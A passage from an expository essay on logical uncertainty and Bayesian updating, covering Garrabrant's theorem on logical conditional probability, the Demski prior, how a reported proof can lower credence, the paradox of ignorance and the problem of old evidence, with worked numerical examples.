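It also runs into difficulty when T is infinite, as PA is. PA's principle of induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property the language can express. An infinite set of axioms can have probability zero under P_∅ even if it is consistent. If the axioms were like independent coin tosses, for instance, the chance that all of them are true would be zero, and P_∅(ψ | T) would be zero divided by zero.

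Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, shows that no clever definition for the infinite case can rescue every property one would want. He considers any function P(s | T) that gives a probability to each sentence s for each consistent theory T, finite or infinite, and asks for three things:

1. If T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
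2. P(s∧r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T+r). This says that adding r as an axiom has the same effect as conditioning on r.
3. If s implies every axiom in a set S, adding S to a theory never lowers the probability of s.

His theorem is that any function with these properties is sometimes certain of a sentence that the theory does not prove.

The proof builds a theory that lowers the probability of a sentence step by step. Take a sentence s that logic alone neither proves nor refutes, and begin with no axioms. At each step, pick a sentence r that s and the axioms so far, taken together, neither prove nor refute. The probabilities of s∧r and s∧¬r add up to the probability of s, so at least one of them is at most half of it. If that one is s∧r, add the axiom s→r. If it is s∧¬r, add s→¬r.

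Say the new axiom is s→r. It rules out only s∧¬r, because s→r is true whenever s is false. The odds on s were P(s | T) to P(¬s | T). By the second condition, they are now P(s∧r | T) to P(¬s | T), at most half their previous value. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten steps and less than 1 to 1,000,000 after twenty.

Together, the axioms from all the steps form one infinite theory. Each axiom follows from ¬s, so by the third condition ¬s is at least as probable under the infinite theory as under each of the finite ones, and its probability must therefore be 1. But the infinite theory doesn't prove ¬s, because each step used an r that s left open, so no step made s impossible.

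The patched definition is worse than Demski's procedure here, because it gives s zero probability. If Demski's process starts with that infinite theory as its axioms, it might draw s first and would keep it, since s is consistent with them, so s has positive probability.

The theorem also helps explain why the two-update problem kept turning up. The Demski prior meets the first condition, and *The two update problem monotonicity* proves that it meets the third. Since it is also certain only of theorems, it must break the second condition. The proof applies that condition only to finite theories, so the prior must break it for some finite theory and a single added axiom. Any other logical prior with the same good properties will have the two-update problem too.

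Dropping the third condition might still avoid the theorem's conclusion. Charlie Steiner argued in a comment that this condition follows from the other two, and Garrabrant agreed for a finite set of axioms. If t is the conjunction of the axioms and s implies t, then P(s | R) = P(s∧t | R) = P(t | R) × P(s | R+t), which cannot be larger than P(s | R+t). An infinite set has no such conjunction, and Garrabrant left open whether the theorem holds without the third condition.

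János Kramár raised a more basic doubt, whether a good conditional probability should have to handle every infinite theory, including those whose axioms no program could list. The theory in the proof is probably one of these. A prior like Demski's gives some weight to any simple pattern in the r's, because it might draw a sentence that describes the pattern. The axioms therefore have to be chosen by looking up P's own probabilities at every step, and a coherent P is not computable. Benya Fallenstein was less reassured. She noted that for a suitable choice of s and the r's, the need to compute those probabilities is the only thing that stops a program from listing the axioms, and that a reasoner in practice will want to have views about computations that take more resources than its own probability estimates do.

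## Can learning that something is provable make it less credible?

A correct proof can lower a reasoner's confidence in a statement in three ways. It may show that the statement has an unwelcome consequence. It may prove something the statement implies, which should raise confidence in the statement but lowers it under some logical priors. Or it may prove the statement itself but be reported by a source the reasoner does not fully trust.

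### Learning that x implies y

When a reasoner conditions on x→y, the probability on x shrinks to the part where y is also true, P(x) × P(y | x), and all the probability on ¬x survives. The odds on x therefore become

P(x | x→y) / P(¬x | x→y) = P(x) / P(¬x) × P(y | x).

Learning x→y lowers confidence in x unless the reasoner was already certain of y given x. In the earlier example with five sentences, the odds on A were 53 to 67, and B had probability 37/53 given A. Learning A→B changes the odds on A to 37 to 67, which is the probability of 0.356 found earlier.

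Demski's real-life example is the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one member from each. It implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Suppose a student is 90% confident in the axiom and has not heard of this result. She thinks the probability that a ball can be doubled this way is 20% if the axiom is true and 10% if it is false, which comes to 19% overall. When she learns of the implication, her confidence in the axiom drops to about 64%, because it implies something she thought implausible. Her confidence that the ball can be doubled rises to about 68%.

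Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, credit the general result to Karl Popper and David Miller, who noticed it in 1983. Several philosophers have objected that learning "if A, then B" should not always count against A. Eva and colleagues think it should, provided that "if A, then B" means A guarantees B. Learning the conditional rules out some of the ways A could have been true but none of the ways it could have been false. A also turns out to imply more than it seemed to, and a statement that implies more is easier to refute.

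Eva and colleagues reply at length to a counterexample by Igor Douven and Richard Dietz. In their example, Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He thinks she probably failed a recent exam. Then someone tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her on a ski trip, and Harry now finds it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues answer that Harry has learned both about the outfit and the conditional, and has to condition on both. If he thought Sue was very unlikely to fail and buy an outfit anyway, his confidence that she passed will normally go up.

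An example with made-up numbers shows how much this reply explains. Suppose Harry assigns a probability of 0.2 to her having passed, and 1/2 to her going on the trip if she passed. He expects her to buy an outfit with probability 1/2 if she passed and is going on the trip, 0.01 if she passed and isn't going, and 0.02 if she failed. Learning about the outfit raises his confidence that she passed from 0.2 to 0.761, and hearing the conditional then lowers it to 0.758. The final number is well above 0.2, as it should be, but the whole increase comes from the outfit, whereas in the story Harry changes his mind when he hears the conditional. He probably takes the remark to mean more than "she did not pass and miss out on a trip". For instance, he may gather that she wouldn't be going skiing if she had failed.

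A mathematical proof is less open to such readings. A proof of x→y rules out the case where x is true and y is false, but it does not establish how likely the other three cases are.

The fall in confidence in x can still be misleading. Let x be the Riemann hypothesis and y the statement that the googolth digit of pi is odd, and suppose that y is true. Then PA proves x→y because it proves y. A reasoner that is 90% confident in x and considers the digit unrelated to it gives y a probability of 1/2 given x. If it learns only that x→y is true, its odds on x halve, and its confidence drops to 82%. If it then reads the proof and sees that the proof just computes the digit, it learns y as well, and its confidence in x returns to 90%. A hostile prover who reports only the implications can lower the reasoner's confidence in x repeatedly.

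### Learning something that φ implies

In the student's case, the news was that the axiom has a certain consequence. Learning that a consequence is *true* is different, and conditioning on it can never lower the statement that implies it. If the reasoner is certain that φ implies s, then φ∧s is exactly as probable as φ, so

P(φ | s) = P(φ) / P(s),

which is at least P(φ). The only cases that drop out are ones where φ was false anyway.

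This requires the reasoner to know about the implication, which a limited reasoner may not. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 0.5 and wrongly thinks that s is less likely if φ is true (0.3) than if φ is false (0.6). Learning that φ implies s lowers the probability of φ to 0.23, and then learning that s is true raises it only to 0.33. In general, the two pieces of news together multiply the odds on φ by P(s | φ)/P(s | ¬φ), using the probabilities from before either arrived. So confirming a consequence of φ can leave φ less credible than it was at the start, if the reasoner initially thought that consequence was less likely given φ than given ¬φ.

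Adding s to the base theory is less predictable than conditioning on it, because the reasoner calculates all its probabilities afresh. Garrabrant calls a logical prior monotonic if adding consequences of φ to the base theory never lowers the probability of φ. More exactly, whenever T proves φ→s for every s in a set S,

P_T(φ) ≤ P_{T∪S}(φ),

where T∪S is T with all the sentences in S as extra axioms. This is the third condition in his theorem about conditional probability.

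Garrabrant proves that the Demski prior is monotonic by comparing two runs of the same draws, one starting from T and the other from T∪S, as in the example with A→B.

- If the run from T eventually accepts every sentence in S, the run from T∪S ends the same way, so φ is true in both or in neither.
- Suppose the run from T rejects some s in S. Its finished list then contains ¬s. Since T proves φ→s, the list also contains ¬φ. So φ is false in the run from T, and the extra axioms cannot make things worse for it.

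No sequence of draws changes φ from true to false, so the probability of φ cannot fall. In the earlier example with a general statement H, taking its five cases as axioms changed H from false to true in 43 of the 128 runs and never from true to false.

Under a monotonic prior, proving that x has an unwelcome consequence y and adding x→y to the base theory as an axiom also never makes x more credible. Since ¬x implies x→y, adding x→y never lowers the probability of ¬x, so it never raises the probability of x. In the example with five sentences, the probability of A fell from 53/120 to 45/120. Conditioning on x→y cannot raise the probability of x either.

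### A prior that is not monotonic

*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* describes a logical prior that works very differently from Demski's. First give every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), such as one that halves with each extra bit of length, and let the weights add up to 1. Then score a probability assignment P against a model M of the base theory as follows:

- A sentence that is true in M contributes μ(φ) × log₂ P(φ).
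- A sentence that is false in M contributes μ(φ) × log₂(1 − P(φ)).

The sum is the Bayes score of P in M. A perfect assignment would score 0, and confident mistakes make the score very negative. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 scores exactly −1 in every model. The Worst Case Bayes prior is the assignment whose lowest score across all models is as high as possible. One can imagine an adversary who sees the probabilities and then picks the model in which they score worst.

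Exactly one assignment achieves this. If two tied for best, a third could be made by taking the geometric mean of their odds on each sentence. In every model, its score would exceed the average of their scores by at least some fixed amount, so neither could have been the best. The assignment is also coherent. If P(φ) differed from P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), a suitable change to the three odds would raise the score by the same amount in every model.

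Garrabrant's counterexample uses two unrelated sentences A and B with very large weights. The four conjunctions A∧B, A∧¬B, ¬A∧B and ¬A∧¬B have much smaller weights, and all other sentences have almost no weight. With no axioms, A and B each get probability 1/2 and each conjunction gets 1/4.

Now add the axiom A∨B, "A or B". It follows from A∧B, so a monotonic prior would leave A∧B at 1/4 or more. Three cases remain: both sentences are true, only A is, or only B is. By symmetry, A and B get the same probability p. Leaving out the weights, the two sentences together score

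- 2 log₂ p if both are true,
- log₂ p + log₂(1 − p) if only one is.

Raising p above 1/2 improves the first score and worsens the second, which is then the lower of the two, so the worst-case score is highest when p is close to 1/2. Given A∨B, exactly one of A and ¬A∧B is true, so ¬A∧B has probability 1 − p, which is also about 1/2. By symmetry, so does A∧¬B. Together these two cases have nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for A∧B.

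The small weights on the conjunctions keep the probability of A∧B from being exactly zero. If each conjunction has a hundredth of A's weight, the best assignment gives A and B about 0.51 each and A∧B about 0.02. When both sentences are true, the improvement in score from slightly raising the probabilities of A and B makes up for the large loss on the lightly weighted A∧B.

If the reasoner conditions on A∨B instead, the probability of A∧B rises from 1/4 to 1/3, since one of four equally likely cases drops out. So a reasoner that is told A∨B becomes more confident in A∧B, while one that takes A∨B as an axiom practically rules A∧B out. Garrabrant abandoned the prior over this, because the Demski prior shows that a logical prior can be monotonic.

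### Learning that φ itself is provable

If the reasoner's own prover finds a proof of φ, the probability of φ goes to 1. If someone else reports a proof, the reasoner conditions on the report r, which multiplies the odds on φ by P(r | φ)/P(r | ¬φ). The report therefore lowers the probability of φ exactly when the reasoner considers r more likely if φ is false than if φ is true. This can't happen if the reasoner is sure that only genuine proofs lead to reports and that only true statements have proofs, because P(r | ¬φ) is then zero and the probability of φ goes to 1. So a report can lower the probability of φ only if the reasoner doubts either that the source has a proof or that the axioms prove only truths.

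Demski discusses both doubts. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, he argues that if a prior allows □φ to be true while φ is false, then conditioning on a theorem prover's results would not much change belief in φ. He therefore builds his prior on GLS, which includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. In his later essay *Questioning GLS Coherence*, he admits that this deals only with the step from □φ to φ. A reasoner can still imagine that its future self has access to a proof of φ although □φ is false. In both essays, his concern is that a proof may fail to support φ. The further claim that a proof could count *against* φ follows from the odds rule.

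The most extreme example comes from Gödel's second theorem. Let C be the consistency of PA, ¬□(0=1), which is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists this instance of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 and that PA itself can prove:

□(□(0=1) → 0=1) → □(0=1).

The left side says that PA proves C, and the right side is ¬C. So PA proves □C → ¬C, "if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent". Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, makes the same point about mathematics as a whole. If there is a proof that no one can prove that two plus two is five, then there is also a proof that two plus two is five, and "math is a lot of bunk". Boolos adds that this conditional is itself provable. A reasoner that is coherent relative to PA must therefore give □C → ¬C probability 1,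 and so

P(C | □C) = 0.

Suppose the reasoner initially assigns probability 0.9 to C, the statement that PA is consistent. It assigns the remaining 0.1 to □C, the statement that PA proves C, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The reasoner therefore treats □C as equivalent to PA being inconsistent. If its own prover had found a proof of C, it would have raised the probability of C to 1, at least until it noticed the contradiction.

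The same thing happens with some statements that do not mention proofs. In the 1970s, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a variant of Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. Their variant, R, can be stated in PA, follows from the axioms of set theory, and implies that PA is consistent. If PA proved R, it would also prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. R would then be false, so P(R | □R) is also 0.

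With most general statements there is little to worry about. Let φ be "every number has property F", where a computation can check F for any given number. If φ is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify it and refute φ. So if φ is false and PA nevertheless proves it, PA is inconsistent. The probability that φ is provable but false is therefore at most P(□(0=1)), which gives

P(φ | □φ) ≥ 1 − P(□(0=1)) / P(□φ).

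A reasoner that gives the inconsistency of PA a probability of 0.001 and a proof of φ in PA a probability of 0.4 will give φ a probability of at least 0.9975 after learning that PA proves it. This lower bound is weak only when the reasoner considers a proof of φ about as unlikely as the inconsistency of PA. For C, the two probabilities are equal, so the lower bound is zero.

### A fallible prover

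In practice, a mathematician who heard that someone had proved R in PA would doubt the report long before she doubted PA. She might suspect a bug in the program or a mistake by the author. This kind of doubt can also lower her credence in φ.

Suppose φ has a prior probability of 0.9, and the reasoner is 90% confident that a certain prover is sound, independently of whether φ is true. A sound prover outputs φ with probability 0.01 if φ is true, since the proof is hard to find, and never if φ is false. An unsound one outputs φ with probability 0.1 if φ is true and with probability 1 if φ is false.

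| Case | Before | Chance of announcement | Both | After announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, φ true | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.30 |
| Sound, φ false | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound, φ true | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.33 |
| Unsound, φ false | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.37 |

The announcement has probability 0.019 if φ is true and 0.1 if φ is false. The odds on φ fall from 9:1 to 1.71:1, so the probability of φ falls from 0.9 to about 0.63. The reasoner's confidence that the prover is sound falls much further, from 0.9 to 0.30.

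An unsound prover can be more likely to report a proof of φ when φ is false. This can happen if φ is a general statement and a bug makes the program swap "proved" and "refuted". If φ is false and has a small counterexample, the program finds it quickly and reports a proof of φ. If φ is true, there is no counterexample to find, and the program rarely reports anything.

Without this asymmetry, the effect disappears. Let s be the probability that the prover is sound and g the chance that a sound prover announces φ if φ is true. Let u and v be the chances that an unsound prover announces φ if it is true and if it is false. The announcement lowers φ exactly when

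(1 − s) × (v − u) > s × g.

A broken prover that announces statements at random has u = v, so its announcements can weaken the report as evidence for φ but cannot turn it into evidence against φ. A small g makes the report more likely to lower the probability of φ, so this risk is greatest when the reported proof is unexpected. The prior probability of φ doesn't appear in the condition.

More trust in the prover also removes the effect. With the other numbers unchanged, the results are as follows.

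| Probability that the prover is sound | φ after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 |

The turning point is at about 0.989. This is high for a new program or an unknown author, but a reasoner can often reach it by asking for the proof and checking it line by line. The prover's reliability then no longer matters, only whether the check was correct and the axioms are sound.

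If the same program, including any bug, serves as the reasoner's own prover, its output counts as an internal proof, and the probability of φ goes to 1 instead of 0.63. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* describes the difference between an internal and an external prover as one of knowledge, since the reasoner knows its own prover perfectly. In a discussion below the essay, Demski says that a reasoner that knows another computer runs the same logic should treat that computer's results like its own. If the prover might have a bug, the reasoner could follow this advice by trusting both copies completely or by giving φ a probability of 0.63 in both cases.

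## Is the better-informed reasoner making a mistake?

In Christiano's scenario, the stronger reasoner has proved the first five cases of the general statement H and still gives H a probability of 0.1. The weaker reasoner hears about the same five cases from the machine and raises its probability for H to 0.78. In *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that this is no paradox. He thinks the stronger reasoner is right to give the cases less weight, because it knows more about why they hold.

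### Explaining away

His argument relies on an effect that statisticians call explaining away. If you find the lawn wet, you will suspect that it rained. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on overnight, rain becomes less likely, even though the sprinkler has no effect on the weather. The wet lawn was evidence of rain because rain would explain it, but the sprinkler explains it too. Gietelink Oldenziel supposes that the stronger reasoner knows of causes besides H that imply the small cases. Those cases then support H less, because some of their support goes to the other causes.

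A small addition to the toy model shows how this works. Let C be some fact that guarantees the first five cases and is unrelated to H, so that it has probability 0.2 whether H is true or false. If H and C are both false, the cases are coin tosses as before. The five cases are then certain to hold if H is true, and hold with probability 0.2 + 0.8/32 = 0.225 if H is false. A reasoner that sees all five hold, but doesn't know whether C is true, arrives at

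P(H | five cases hold) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.225) ≈ 0.33.

If it then learns that C is true, the probability of H drops back to 0.1, because C would have produced the five cases anyway. If it learns that C is false, the probability rises to 0.78. A reasoner that knew about C from the start would stay at 0.1 through all five reports, as the stronger reasoner does. Gietelink Oldenziel infers that the weaker reasoner should also lower its confidence in H if it learns of the causes.

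Mathematics has real examples of this. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who tries the first ten values might begin to believe that it always gives a prime. A number theorist knows why the first forty values are prime. The reason involves unique factorisation in a number system built from the square root of −163, and it does not extend to larger n. At n = 40 the formula gives 41². She is therefore right not to treat the first forty values as evidence for the general claim.

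### Is a computation a cause?

The stronger reasoner in Christiano's scenario has only computed the small cases and has no such insight. Another commenter on the essay objected that the supposed causes "are just the direct computation" of those cases. The commenter says the cases would have no bearing on H if someone had picked them because they hold. Without such selection, they should still support H, even for a reasoner that has already computed them.

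Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he meant evidence other than direct computation that leads the stronger reasoner to believe the cases. He also agreed that seeing the cases should raise confidence in H even when the reasoner knows the causes. This concedes most of the commenter's point, since Christiano's stronger reasoner does not need such other evidence.

The toy model shows why computation doesn't explain the cases away. C had no effect on H by itself because C was equally likely whether H was true or false. But the event "my computation shows that φ(3) holds" is twice as likely if H is true as if H is false, just like the machine's report, so it doubles the odds on H.

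The same is true of most proofs. Suppose the reasoner finds a short, clever proof of φ(3) that has nothing to do with the other cases. For this to leave the probability of H unchanged, such a proof must be equally likely to exist whether H is true or false. But if H is false, φ(3) holds only half the time, and a false case has no proof. Clever proofs would then have to be twice as common among cases that hold by luck as among cases that hold because H is true. A similar assumption is reasonable for lawns, since a lawn that is wet without rain must have got wet some other way. But in arithmetic, every true case has a proof whether or not H is true, and it is hard to see why clever proofs should be more common among cases that hold by luck.

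### Many separate explanations

Demski's comment on the essay begins with a point that he says supports Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that there is no paradox. The stronger reasoner gives H a probability of only 0.1 even *conditional on* the cases, so it is not ignoring evidence that it considers relevant. In the end, though, Demski does not accept the claim.

One reason is that Demski thinks separate explanations should have the opposite effect. If a single explanation covers the first two cases and does not apply to later ones, he agrees that those cases lose their force as evidence for H. The number theorist's explanation of the first forty primes is of this kind. But suppose φ(x1), φ(x2), φ(x3) and so on each have a different, unrelated explanation. Then nothing explains why they all turn out true. The more unrelated explanations there are, the stranger this looks, and he thinks H should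 become more probable.

His conclusion holds in the toy model if explanations are equally common among lucky and lawful cases. Suppose half of all true cases have their own neat explanation. Each case then has one with probability 1/2 if H is true, but 1/4 if H is false, because the case itself then has only a 1/2 chance of being true. Finding five separate explanations is therefore 32 times as likely if H is true, which raises the probability of H to 0.78, the same as if the machine had reported the five cases. Demski's argument does allow for a hidden reason that covers more than five cases but not all of them. A reasoner who takes that possibility seriously should assign it part of the increase in probability that would otherwise go to H.

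### Averaging over orders of learning

Gietelink Oldenziel wants the reasoner's confidence in H not to depend on the order in which it learns the cases and their causes. He proposes using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. If the members join one at a time, each member's contribution is the amount it adds to the gains when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible joining orders. In the essay, the members are pieces of evidence.

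When the reasoner sees two cases from the original toy model, the first raises the probability of H from 0.10 to 0.18, and the second raises it from 0.18 to 0.31. Each case comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets credit for the average of the two increases, about 0.10.

Now let F be the fact that all five cases hold, and let C be the cause that guarantees them.

| Order | Change due to F | Change due to C | P(H) at the end |
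|---|---|---|---|
| F, then C | +0.23 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| C, then F | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | +0.115 | −0.115 | 0.10 |

F gets positive credit here even though C explains it completely, which fits Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that on his proposal the cases still count in favour of H. But the Shapley value only divides the total change between F and C, and in this example that total is zero. A reasoner that updates by conditioning ends at 0.10 whether it learns F or C first, and F's positive share is no reason for it to believe H more strongly than before.

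Order matters for a reasoner that doesn't condition on its own proofs. Its probability for H ends at 0.78 if the machine reports the five cases before the reasoner proves them, and at 0.10 if the reasoner proves them first. The Shapley value can't be applied directly, because it requires each set of facts to have a single value regardless of order. The reasoner knows the same five cases either way, and under its original prior they give H a probability of 0.78, not the 0.44 obtained by averaging the two results.

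### Do more accurate beliefs stay more accurate?

Demski also rejects the defence because he takes Christiano's example to be about accuracy. In the earlier Brier score calculation, the more accurate reasoner scored worse. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a reasoner always expects to score best by announcing its actual probabilities.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities a reasoner gave to the correct answer for each statement. A perfect score is 0, and worse beliefs give more negative scores. Suppose H is true and we score both reasoners on H and the first five cases. The weaker reasoner initially gives each case a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55.

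| | Weaker reasoner | Stronger reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Five cases, before the reports | 5 × ln 0.55 = −2.99 | 0 |
| H, before the reports | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Total before | −5.29 | −2.30 |
| Total after | ln 0.78 = −0.25 | −2.30 |

The stronger reasoner again starts ahead and ends behind, so Demski's question has the same answer under this rule.

Such reversals also occur outside arithmetic. Suppose Ann is nearly certain that her brother's train was cancelled and that he therefore missed a wedding. If she learned that the train ran, she would be 99% sure that he was there. Ben knows that the train ran, but thinks it equally likely that the brother went or stayed at home. The train ran and the brother was at the wedding. Ben's beliefs are more accurate at first, but Ann's become more accurate than his once she learns that the train ran. This holds on any sensible measure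 of accuracy, so no such measure can guarantee that the more accurate of two arbitrary priors will remain more accurate after an update.

A guarantee might still be possible if we consider only priors where one reasoner has the other's beliefs plus some extra knowledge. If the stronger reasoner gained that knowledge by conditioning, the toy model shows no reversal, because the five reports would only let the weaker reasoner catch up. More generally, under a proper scoring rule, a reasoner never expects conditioning on a further truth to worsen its score, for much the same reason that it never expects to lose from free evidence in Good's theorem.

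This holds only on average. Suppose a scientist gives three rival theories probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the first is true. She learns that the third is false, and conditioning raises the other two to 0.18 and 0.82. Her Brier score over the three theories rises from 1.22 to 1.34, which means she is less accurate, even though she has only learned something true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to blame the measure, because he thinks conditioning on a truth surely makes one's beliefs better. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that counterexamples to the standard scoring rules are ubiquitous.

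However, the weaker reasoner would still score higher after the reports under any other measure that rewards confidence in truths. Both reasoners are then certain of the five cases, but the weaker one gives more probability to H, which is true.

The stronger reasoner scores better if H is false and the first five cases hold by luck. It then scores ln 0.9 = −0.11, while the weaker reasoner, misled by the examples, scores ln 0.22 = −1.52. But under their shared prior, H is true 78% of the time when the first five cases hold, so the weaker reasoner's expected score is −0.53 and the stronger one's is −1.82. The stronger reasoner's caution would help only if the shared prior overstated how much five cases support H. Someone who thinks it does should change the prior, which would make the weaker reasoner more cautious too.

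### The problem of old evidence

Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that the paradox of ignorance is closely related, perhaps identical, to a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980 with an example from astronomy. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and it shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can account for. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts it. Physicists count this as strong support for the theory. But if E is the observed shift and T is the theory, E already had a probability of about 1. Then P(T∧E) = P(T), and

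P(T | E) = P(T∧E) / P(E) = P(T).

So E seems to give T no support, just as H gets no support from a case that the stronger reasoner has already proved.

The two situations differ in timing. Nobody could have raised the probability of general relativity on first learning about Mercury's orbit, because the theory didn't exist yet. The stronger reasoner had H in mind all along and could have raised its probability after proving each case. Demski also doubts that the explaining-away defence would help with old evidence, even if it worked for the paradox of ignorance. The Mercury case supports his doubt, since astronomers were sure of the shift in its orbit but had no accepted cause for it.

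A natural reply to Glymour is to ask how probable T would have been given E if physicists had not already known E, but it is hard to say what they would have believed. One commenter on the essay suggested that language models could make this testable, either by training a model only on texts from before a certain date, so that it lacks the later evidence, or by showing several copies the same evidence in different orders. Another commenter doubted that one could keep all the later information out. He also saw the paradox in his own reading of history. As a newcomer, he could take odd ideas seriously and see whether the facts he learned later supported them, whereas an expert already knew the facts and had dismissed the ideas.

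### Learning that the theory implies the evidence

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed that Einstein learned X in 1915, the fact that T implies E, rather than E itself. A logically omniscient reasoner could not learn X, because it would have known X as soon as it understood T. Garber therefore treats X as a separate sentence with no internal structure, whose probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He requires only that a reasoner who accepts both T and X also accept E, that is, P(T∧X∧E) = P(T∧X). He then shows that learning X can raise the probability of T even if E was already certain.

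Ellery Eells objected that there may be no moment at which the scientist learns X. She may have designed the theory to produce E, in which case she knew X as soon as she had the theory. And once she has learned X, she already knows it, just as she already knows E, yet Mercury's orbit still counts in favour of general relativity today. John Earman objected that Garber had shown only that X *can* raise the probability of T for some coherent reasoner, not that it *should* do so for a sensible one.

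Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson responded in 2015 with conditions under which learning X must raise the probability of T. They read X as "T adequately explains E" and add a second statement, Y, that a rival theory adequately explains E, which gives four possible situations. The conditions are that T is more credible in each situation where X is true than in each where X is false, except that T may be equally credible when both theories explain E and when neither does. The following made-up probabilities for T satisfy these conditions.

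| | A rival explains E | No rival explains E |
|---|---|---|
| T explains E | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| T does not explain E | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the four situations are equally likely, T starts at 0.30, and learning X raises it to 0.45.

Also in 2015, Jan Sprenger combined Garber's idea with the natural reply to Glymour. He takes the probability of E given T to be the probability E would have if one supposed T without taking E for granted. For example, suppose T has probability 0.1, and X has probability 0.5 whether or not T is true. If T is true and implies E, then E is certain. Otherwise E has probability 0.2. Someone who knows E but not X should then give T a probability of 0.25. When she learns X, the odds on T rise from 1:3 to 5:9, which raises its probability to 0.36.

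Garber's proposal doesn't help the stronger reasoner, who has no implication left to discover. H is the claim that φ holds for every number, so both reasoners know before they begin that H implies φ(3).

Hartmann and Fitelson's first statement is equally useless to the stronger reasoner if H counts as explaining its cases, but their second could help. The reasoner is then already in the top row of the table, where its probability for H is 0.45, but it can still find out which column it is in. Discovering a rival explanation would lower that probability to 0.30, and ruling one out would raise it to 0.60. This is Gietelink Oldenziel's argument in other terms. It justifies less confidence in H when the reasoner actually knows of a rival explanation, and more when the reasoner has found that there is none.

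Sprenger's approach offers the stronger reasoner the most help. The reasoner can ask how likely the five cases would be if H were false and it had not yet computed them. In the toy model, that likelihood is 1/32, which gives H a probability of 0.78. But the reasoner has to decide which results to set aside, and it gets 0.78 only if it sets aside all five. If it sets aside only φ(3) and treats the other four as background that leaves H at 0.1, it gets 0.18. Physicists face a similar choice, with even less to guide them, when they decide how to imagine a world in which nobody had measured Mercury's orbit.

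### How a statement is true

A reasoner that is certain of the five cases may still be unsure *why* they hold. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, proposes an update rule that takes this into account. Ordinary conditioning is rigid, in the sense that learning E multiplies the probability of every more specific way E could be true by the same factor. Yablo thinks this is often wrong, because the way we learn E can give us hints about how it is true.

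In one of his examples, Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one coin landed heads. Conditioning on this gives two heads a probability of 1/3. That is correct if a curtain hid both coins and you read on a sign that they did not both land tails. But if you saw one coin land heads, and couldn't tell whose it was, before a curtain hid the other, then the hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so the probability of two heads is 1/2.

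Yablo calls the facts that make a statement true its truthmakers. Al's coin landing heads is one truthmaker for "at least one coin landed heads", and Betty's is another. His rule, active conditioning, considers the event O through which the reasoner learned E and asks what that event may have shown it:

P_new(H) = Σ_t P_new(O shows t) × P_old(H | O shows t).

Here t ranges over the truthmakers of E and their combinations, and "O shows t" means that t is the most that O reveals. When you see one unidentified coin, O shows either Al's heads or Betty's heads, with probability 1/2 each. In both cases the other coin has an even chance of heads, so the rule gives 1/2.

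Under this rule, logically equivalent statements can support different conclusions. Suppose your ankle hurts, and you think it 50% likely to be broken, whether or not it is sprained. A doctor tells you that it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditioning leaves the chance of a break at 0.5. Yablo thinks the chance should usually go up. If the doctor's examination is equally likely to have shown a sprain without settling whether there is a break, or to have shown both injuries, the new probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

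The rule descends from one that Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. In Jeffrey's example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight, and her probabilities for green, blue and violet change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She was certain both before and after looking that the cloth was green, blue or violet, but she learned a good deal about how that statement was true. Yablo notes that the same idea applies whether or not the statement itself is news.

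This suggests how a stronger reasoner that has already proved the five cases could still learn from them. Suppose it studies its proofs and decides there is a 40% chance that they reflect some fact covering every number, whether or not PA can prove that fact. If they do, H is certain. If they reflect only five separate facts, suppose the probability of H stays at 0.1. The new probability of H is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the proofs all used a trick that works only for small numbers, the 40% chance would fall to zero and the probability of H would stay at 0.1. Mathematicians do something like this when they work through small cases by hand to see whether the argument generalises.

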